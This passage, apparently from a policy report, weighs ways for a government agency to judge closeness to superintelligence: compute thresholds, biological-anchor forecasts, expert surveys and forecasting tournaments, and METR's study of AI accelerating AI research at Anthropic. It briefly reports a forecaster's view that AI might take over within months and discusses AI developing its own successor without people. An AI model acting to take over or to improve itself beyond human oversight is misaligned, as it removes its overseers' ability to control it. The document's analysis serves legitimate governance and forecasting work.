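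The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely disclose their training compute. Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared today's standard type of network, the transformer, with an older type. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most gains grow with scale in this way, developers limited to small runs benefit less from them, and the compute needed for a given ability will fall below a threshold more slowly than the headline rates imply. The experiment's runs were far smaller than those of frontier models, so the result is only suggestive.

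Distillation is a quicker way to save compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" and gets much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a student of a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the EU threshold. The Act's recitals count computation spent on producing synthetic training data but do not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

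### Computation after pre-training

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training. The work that followed pre-training usually took about 1% as much compute, although it could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. That advice is now outdated because reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, has become a large part of how developers improve models. A year later, a study by Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's weights.

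The formula 6 × *N* × *D* is a poor guide to the compute used in reinforcement learning. A model may generate many long attempts for each useful update, and generating each token takes about two operations per parameter. Generating 10 trillion tokens of attempts with the example model would add 8 × 10^24 operations, more than a fifth of its pre-training compute, not counting the compute used to learn from them.

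Training compute, however defined, excludes the computation used when people run the model. With more of that computation, a model can reason for longer before it answers, or make a hundred attempts and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU's and the US order's thresholds ignore this, and suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if users devote enough computation to each question. These figures are illustrative, and the actual trade-off varies by task.

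For the example model, a job of 100 million tokens, the most AISI allows on its hacking ranges, takes about 8 × 10^19 operations. Training the model took 450,000 times as many. A user can therefore go from requesting a one-line answer to running days of automated work without noticeably changing total compute. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost about threefold a year, not counting savings from competition and cheaper hardware.

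Giving a model more computation when it runs can add only so much capability. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to make good use of most of it, because getting past each plateau takes research. It also cites a test on which results kept improving as computation increased 10,000-fold. Whether a model crossed a legal threshold that included this computation would depend on how each customer used it, which a developer can't know in advance.

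### Models that broke the ranking

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest example of a better model that used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have put the weaker one first. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training if it had continued the growth of earlier GPT models.

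GPT-4.5 may also have been worse at coding than a smaller model, Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought so. His claim is an outsider's guess, but the result wouldn't be surprising, because coding ability depends heavily on training after the main run.

Two Chinese models from 2025 are a harder case for the EU's threshold. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 each took about 3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. The formula gives a similar figure, 3.3 × 10^24, for DeepSeek's model, which activates 37 billion parameters per token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Unless later training at least tripled the total, both models fell below the EU's 10^25 presumption threshold, although they were among the best models with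 public weights at the time.

No comparable public figures exist for the leading models of late 2026. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, so the reversal may have been temporary.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential attempt to forecast AI progress from computing power is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. It estimates when there will be AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI might arrive before superintelligence or only with it.

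She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Then she projected how quickly methods would improve, chips would get cheaper and developers would raise their spending. Her forecast is the date when developers could afford the required compute.

The anchors are biological quantities that stand in for the unknown computing requirement. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a person performs about 10^24 in their first billion seconds, or 32 years. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history together performed roughly 10^41 operations. Cotra gave most weight to anchors between these extremes, in which the network is about as large as a brain and the amount of training it needs varies. The result was a median date of about 2050.

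It is too early to judge that date, but one of the forecast's inputs already looks wrong. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years would have reduced the requirement about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months implies a reduction of about 500-fold, so the forecast underestimated efficiency gains by a factor of about 100.

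Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in August 2022. Sarma and colleagues report that compute also grew faster than the original report assumed, and they cite later analyses with updated trends that give central estimates around 2030. Those analyses also draw on Tom Davidson's successor to the report, which adds the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. The central estimate moved twenty years in five years, which is a poor record for a forecast of a date, and the error was in the same direction as AISI's on hacking. The report's central premise, that developers would keep buying more compute and getting more capable models for it, has held up better, though many researchers doubted it in 2020.

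Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the brain's use of computation is a very poor guide to how much a differently designed system needs. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that year that the anchors were meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. Even as bounds, they exclude very little, because the example model exceeds the lifetime anchor by a factor of 36 without having transformed the world, and the evolution anchor is still many orders of magnitude away. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has systematically replicated either Cotra's model or Davidson's, and that modest changes to the biological inputs can shift the forecast by decades.

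### A measure of danger or a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her reasons include the computation used when people run a model. The Chinese models and GPT-5 have since strengthened her case.

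Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. In their scheme, crossing a threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results determine which safeguards the developer needs. Other metrics might track risk better, but a regulator can't test a model before it exists.

The two sides agree that compute should not settle how dangerous a model is, but they still disagree about how often a compute filter misses a model that matters. For an agency concerned with superintelligence, the filter has worked fairly well. The known misses were strong models somewhat behind the frontier, and developers at the frontier have tended to spend their efficiency gains on larger training runs instead of saving the money. The misses are more serious for an agency concerned with weapons, because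 a model behind the frontier could still help someone build a weapon.

The threshold has to change to remain a useful filter. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, but the regulator's workload is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Another of their options is to set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. The Commission can change the threshold, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, as published on AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

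A computing threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the agency focused on the leading companies. However, it doesn't mark a fixed level of capability, because a model above it in 2028 would be far more capable than one above it today.

### Using compute to judge closeness

No known amount of training compute corresponds to superintelligence. Even for transformative AI, a different target, Cotra's estimates of the compute required span 17 orders of magnitude. An agency therefore can't use a company's compute to calculate how close its AI system is to superintelligence.

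An agency can use compute to notice unusually large training runs. If a developer reserves enough chips for a run ten times larger than any before, the agency has a reason to expect a stronger model than the trend implies, and a few weeks to start preparing tests. The absence of such a run is much weaker evidence that no such model is coming. Epoch AI observed in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

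Compute also gives a rough idea of who could reach superintelligence first. Suppose a company can afford 1% of the leader's compute and its budget stays the same. If efficiency triples each year, the company would match the leader's present model in about four years. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, it would take two. An agency could reasonably give less attention to such a company, unless the company can steal or distil the leader's model.

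Compute figures would be most useful to an agency if it compared them with test results. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, mainly to catch false reports. If the reports are accurate, the same comparison measures how fast efficiency is improving at the frontier, which outsiders can only estimate at between 2 and 50 times a year. A sharp rise in that rate could mean that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, well before anyone trained a larger model. The agency would need confidential compute figures from every leading developer, including figures for internal models and for reinforcement learning. Of the companies that had released reasoning models by 2025, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods or compute.

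## Expert surveys, panels and forecasting tournaments

Test results, trend lines and compute figures don't extend to superintelligence, so somebody has to judge how the evidence fits together and what lies beyond it. An agency can collect these judgements systematically by asking knowledgeable people for probabilities, a method called expert elicitation (unrelated to the capability elicitation used in model tests). Their estimates can address Congress's question directly, unlike benchmark results, but how much an agency should trust them depends mostly on how accurate the same people's past forecasts have been.

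The cheapest design is a mass survey, in which organisers put the same questions to thousands of researchers once. The result shows what a profession thinks, but nobody checks whether any respondent is good at forecasting. For a structured panel, organisers choose a smaller group, ask its members new questions every month or so, and collect their reasons along with their numbers. In a forecasting tournament, organisers also score the forecasters against what happened, so every question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. A panel becomes a tournament as the outcomes of its short-run questions become known and organisers can score its members.

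### How to score a forecast

Many tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave 5% to an event that happened scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and one who gave 50% scores 0.25. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have done better by answering 50% every time.

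Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term depends only on the event, and the squared term is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

The formula also shows why a track record takes so long to build. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%. A forecaster who always says 60% scores only 0.01 worse per question on average than one who always says 70%, while chance typically shifts that gap by about 0.09 on a single question. Both would have to answer roughly 340 independent questions before the expected gap was twice its standard error.

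In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues found that too few forecasts about advanced AI have resolved to check their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur.

### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports the best-known mass survey, from October 2023. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the series, says the survey had 2,778 participants who had published at six leading AI venues, up from about 700 people and two venues in 2022.

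One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of the 1,714 respondents was a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060. Researchers had a good reason to change their minds, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Still, the central estimate moved by 13 years in 14 months, so the 2022 estimate can't have had a firm basis, and the new one may not have one either.

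Another question was about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2116, down from 2164. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues say the later date also requires economic deployment, but the definition only requires that such machines could be built. It seems more likely that people imagine something different when they read "occupation" than when they read "task".

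Smaller changes in wording matter too. The organisers asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that this kind of framing effect can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years, as much as the whole shift between 2022 and 2023. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. An official who quotes "2047" is therefore quoting a figure that depends on the analysts' choices as well as the researchers' opinions.

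AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in a newer wave in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, highlights that the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one such problem, on the equations that govern fluid flow, in September 2026 and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

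### The scored record

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) shows that they underestimated the June 2022 scores on both. They expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%, a level they had expected in 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. But they slightly overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

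The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran a larger exercise in 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 80 specialists in AI and other risks and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by the institute's 2025 review. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

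| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists' 8.6% forecast of a gold medal at the Olympiad has a Brier score of 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast has a score of 0.95. Both scores are very poor, and they are close together even though the specialists thought a gold medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did. A year later, several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

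Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat that rule.

On short-run questions with good data, an agency could have done as well by extrapolating the trend as by paying for a panel. Human judgement should add the most where no trend exists, for example on whether high benchmark scores will turn into research ability, but hardly anyone has been scored on those questions.

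Forecasters did better in a survey of 421 people that the website AI Digest ran at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on RE-Bench, which tests AI systems on machine-learning research tasks, but too low on Cybench's hacking puzzles (a forecast of 62% against a result of 82%) and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. This was an easier test than the institute's, because they were forecasting only a year ahead and OpenAI's o3 had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% when some of them answered. Still, the results show that informed people do not always underestimate AI.

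### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the closest thing to what an agency would need, a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which answers new questions roughly every month for three years. It started with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

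In the panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, the organisers asked about AGI. They defined it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039.

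The headline "AGI by 2050" therefore makes the experts sound more confident than they were. Half of 80% is 40%, so they gave roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and by the same arithmetic about 20% by 2039. (This is approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers.)

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts are already out of date. In the same round, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts also gave even odds that the figure would reach eight hours by 2030. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, as they were in METR's 2025 data, its 80% horizon is already roughly seven to ten hours.

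In October 2026, Todd, who sits on the panel, checked forecasts on other questions against the results. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, more than most panellists expected, but it had reached 94% by September. He had also predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. That was well above the average forecast, but AI had already scored 53% a year before that date.

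His explanation is partly statistical. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, so he forecast a rate between the two. He also treated every percentage point as the same amount of progress. If a model's odds of success grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 18%, so a benchmark with low scores is closer to being solved than it looks. He thinks his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

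The panel has also had problems with question wording. One early question described several scenarios for 2030 and asked members to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The institute first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. But a person who is 70% sure that the slow scenario will happen may expect nearly all panellists to choose it if it does, and the question does not record that 70%. *A major flaw* (2025) made this objection, among others, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes the corrections that followed. A government agency that made the same mistake in a statutory report might have influenced legislation before anyone noticed.

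### Experts can misjudge the present

Experts often misjudge even what AI can do today, sometimes overestimating it and sometimes underestimating it.

In July 2025 the institute published a study that asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts thought this would take until 2030 or later, but a model had already done it in early 2025. The experts knew the biology very well but lacked recent experience with the models, which an agency could have given them in an afternoon.

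METR's 2025 trial of software developers found the opposite error. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it raised their time by 19%. After the trial, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside specialists in economics and machine learning did worse, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

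METR's later results suggest a real speed-up, though they are much harder to interpret. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which it would have helped most, so METR thinks these figures understate the gain.

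Although the original trial is a poor guide to what today's agents can do for a programmer, it is useful for judging how much weight to give programmers' own estimates. People who have just finished the work can be wrong about whether the tool helped, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points. Much of the evidence about research automation rests on similar self-reports.

### Benchmarks and real-world effects

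Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, perhaps partly because of which benchmarks they were asked about. Organisers tend to pick hard but famous tests, which are the ones developers work hardest to beat. A panel asked about a hundred obscure tasks might be more accurate, or might even overestimate progress.

For the effects of AI in the world, the record is mixed:

| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
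|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | LEAP | 4% | 5.7% |
| Share of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem in 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2% | About 0.6% |

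AI revenue has exceeded nearly everyone's forecasts, including those of people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030. Public concern rose far less than they expected. Most forecasters predicted, correctly so far, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The AI Digest forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. They gave 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge their skill.

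In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds the same split in a famous individual forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. His predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues that extending straight lines on a chart worked for capability but does not work for these other subjects, which increasingly determine what happens with AI.

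The evidence supports adjusting benchmark forecasts upwards, but it would be a mistake for an agency to move every forecast earlier as a fixed rule. Although superintelligence is a capability, like the skills that benchmarks measure, how soon it arrives probably depends on how much AI helps with real research. Clean test scores can mislead about that, and METR's programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. For dates of AGI or superintelligence, the evidence supports a wider range, with more weight on early dates than the surveys give.

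### Insiders and the revisions of November 2026

People inside AI companies have an advantage because they have seen models that outsiders haven't. But many of them joined because they already expected powerful AI soon, and they own shares whose value depends on that expectation. An agency that asked only insiders would get early dates for superintelligence whatever the evidence was.

Selection also affects forecasts from outside the companies. AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at AI venues, and their respondents put the same milestone in 2047. The published researchers were not obviously better judges, however, and within the AI Digest group, people with early dates scored about as well as people with late ones. Grace and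 colleagues checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, but that check can't show whether people with strong views were more likely to respond.

Todd finds that company leaders, despite their stake in the answer, were only a little too optimistic. Events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, and their forecasts were closer than the superforecasters'. However, Todd chose which statements to score, and a leader who makes many vague predictions can point to a few that seem right.

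In November 2026 several prominent forecasters moved their AI timelines sharply earlier in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research. Writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a factor that high by November had less than a 4% chance under the group's most aggressive model.

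All of these forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define it as the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would be close to what most researchers call superintelligence. LEAP's median expert gave an easier milestone about a 20% chance by 2039.

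Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects other revised forecasts. Paul Christiano, who once led safety work at CAISSI's predecessor, thinks AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. The news had reached defence officials by 19 November, when the trade publication Defense One ran Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, with a headline about experts who thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

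Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their change of mind, and Mowshowitz presents the other revisions as responses to it. If METR's estimate is wrong, the revisions are probably all wrong too, so an official who counted them as five or six independent expert opinions could overestimate the strength of the case.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* people's errors all have the same spread and a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

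*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 100 is worth about two independent experts. With a correlation of 0.1, it is worth about nine. Sarma and colleagues take comfort from the fact that surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and call these methods independent. They are only partly so, since the people who answer surveys and trade on markets read the same charts.

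This doesn't make the November forecasters wrong, but it does mean that the agency should spend its effort checking METR's estimate rather than counting the people who believe it. The forecasters published their earlier numbers, admitted that the new evidence had surprised them, and explained which inputs they had changed, which is better practice than most institutions manage.

### Running a panel that people could trust

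A public body can host this kind of work. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago issued *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), with the usual notice that the views were the authors' own. An agency that wanted to endorse a panel's forecasts would have to do more than publish them.

An agency could begin by testing its panellists. Engineers have long used a method from the mathematician Roger Cooke to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents. Each expert gives ranges for a set of quantities that the organisers know and the expert doesn't, and the organisers give more weight to experts whose ranges are both narrow and right. AI agencies are unusually well placed to write such questions because they have unpublished test results. Before AISI publishes a result, it could ask the panel how many attempts out of ten the model needed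 to solve a new cyber range, or how many hours it took. The answers would be available within weeks and would show who understands current models, which the biosecurity experts did not.

If an agency weights panellists' forecasts by their past scores, the weights should differ only modestly. Detecting small differences in skill takes hundreds of questions, and an agency might manage 50 a year. In the 2022 tournament, there was also no significant link between accuracy on short-run questions and views about long-run risks. A good score can show that someone follows AI closely and states honest probabilities, but it is weak evidence that their date for superintelligence is more accurate than other panellists' dates. Until an agency has enough scored answers to distinguish its panellists by skill, it would probably do better to use a simple median.

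Correcting for a shared bias may be easier than finding the best individual forecasters. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is by political scientists who regularly survey experts about threats to American democracy. Because their experts have tended to be too pessimistic, they publish an adjusted forecast alongside the raw one. An agency could do the same for AI benchmarks, where the bias has mostly been in the opposite direction, and drop the correction when it stops working.

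The agency should also publish the disagreement among its experts. If five panellists say 2% and five say 60%, the average is 31%, which none of them believes. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Reporting only the median leaves out both. Sarma and colleagues recommend finding out whether the experts disagree about facts, theories or values, because another test can settle only a dispute about facts.

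When forecasters disagree, a government's choice of whom to ask can decide policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, so a government that had resolved to act at 10% would have acted on the first figure but not the second. The estimate also rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Conditional forecasts like this are more useful to an agency than a bare date, because the agency can test whether the condition holds.

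Company employees should probably give evidence to the panel and answer its questions, but the agency should report their answers separately. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Excluding insiders would lose the best-informed people, but including their answers in the median would give critics an easy reason to dismiss it. Every panellist should declare their employers, shareholdings and any public campaigning for or against a pause.

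The agency may not need human forecasters for everything. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents probably now match skilled humans on ForecastBench, the institute's running test of forecasting ability, though de Neufville works with one of the companies that build these agents. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so cheap AI forecasts would let an agency ask hundreds of questions and rerun them whenever a model came out. Alexander adds that nobody yet knows how well AI handles conditional questions, which are the ones an agency most needs.

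Using AI models to forecast AI progress raises further difficulties. The best general models come from the companies the agency is assessing, and a model trained on the public debate draws on the same METR charts as everyone else. An agency could reasonably publish AI forecasts next to human ones and score them by the same rules, but leave them out of the panel's median. If the AI forecasts began to beat those of every human panellist by a wide margin, that would also be evidence about how close AI was to superintelligence.

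## Evidence from inside the companies on AI doing AI research

Most of the forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 did so because METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR found its evidence inside the company and would not have found it by testing released models.

Research automation means that AI systems do AI research with less and less human help. If they take over much of that research, progress can speed up while every released model still fits the old trend. An agency could miss the change, because tests measure only existing models and trend lines are reliable only if whatever drove past progress continues. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by the Georgetown University research centre, describes research automation as a potential source of major strategic surprise. Experts disagree about how likely such a surprise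 is, and some observers see AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. The end point would be a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and does not regard it as inevitable.

### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

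People often call this process recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for any technology that helps improve itself, while others reserve it for growth without human involvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, defines a narrower idea called self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs do not grow.

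A simple model shows what this requires. Hold the number of researchers and chips fixed, and suppose that capability has just doubled. The better AI now makes research *s* times as fast. But researchers have used up the easiest ideas, so the next doubling takes *d* times as much work. If the last doubling took a time *T*, the next one takes

*T* × *d* / *s*

Progress speeds up if *s* is greater than *d* and slows down if it is smaller. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, three cases look like this:

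| Research speeds up by (*s*) | Next doubling needs (*d*) | Successive doublings, in months | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times the work | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 40 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times the work | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 1.2 times | 1.5 times the work | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3 | 98 months |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 60 months. That is impossible, so some limit must raise *d* or lower *s* before then, but the model can't predict when.

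*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number. Small improvements compound from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. According to the paper, a system can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. In the simple model, if *d*/*s* is 0.97, the second doubling takes only 11 days less than the first, a difference no benchmark could detect.

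Fast progress also doesn't show that the feedback is self-sustaining. If a company doubles its researchers' productivity once, perhaps by buying better software, every doubling time in the table halves but *d*/*s* stays the same. An agency that learns only that the pace of progress has doubled can't tell whether it will double again. It needs separate estimates of how much each new model helps and how much harder the work is getting. Two of the nine economists, writing in a research note for METR (2026), say the most uncertain relationship is how much the rate of algorithmic progress rises as models improve.

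### The argument from computing power

The main reason to expect the feedback to fade is that AI research needs experiments. A researcher with a new idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works, and an AI that thinks ten times faster than a person still has to wait for the result. Suppose waiting for experiments takes 40% of a project, and AI does the other 60% ten times faster. The project then takes 46% as long, so it is about 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would make it only 2.5 times as fast. If the number of chips stays fixed, *s* falls towards 1 as waiting takes up a growing share of the time, while *d* doesn't change.

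Defenders of rapid acceleration reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they can test an idea on a smaller model, stop a failing run early, or see that an experiment isn't worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something close to this by giving AI models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments every time, so differences in coding skill could not affect the comparison. The study also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

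Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model in December 2025 would have been much less efficient than the best human attempts.

This weakens the argument from computing power, because getting the same findings from fewer experiments is like having more chips. But eight tasks is a small sample, and tasks that fit a study's budget may be weak evidence about research on frontier models, where a single run can take months. The recruits may also have been less skilled than the leading companies' best researchers. And choosing experiments for a task someone else has set is easier than choosing which problem to work on. After all, METR's researchers found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

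The two economists list other ways an acceleration could end. Data or the chips needed to run the models could run short, or the gains could apply only to particular algorithms or to research tasks. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and conclude that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of these questions at any company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use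 of its models.

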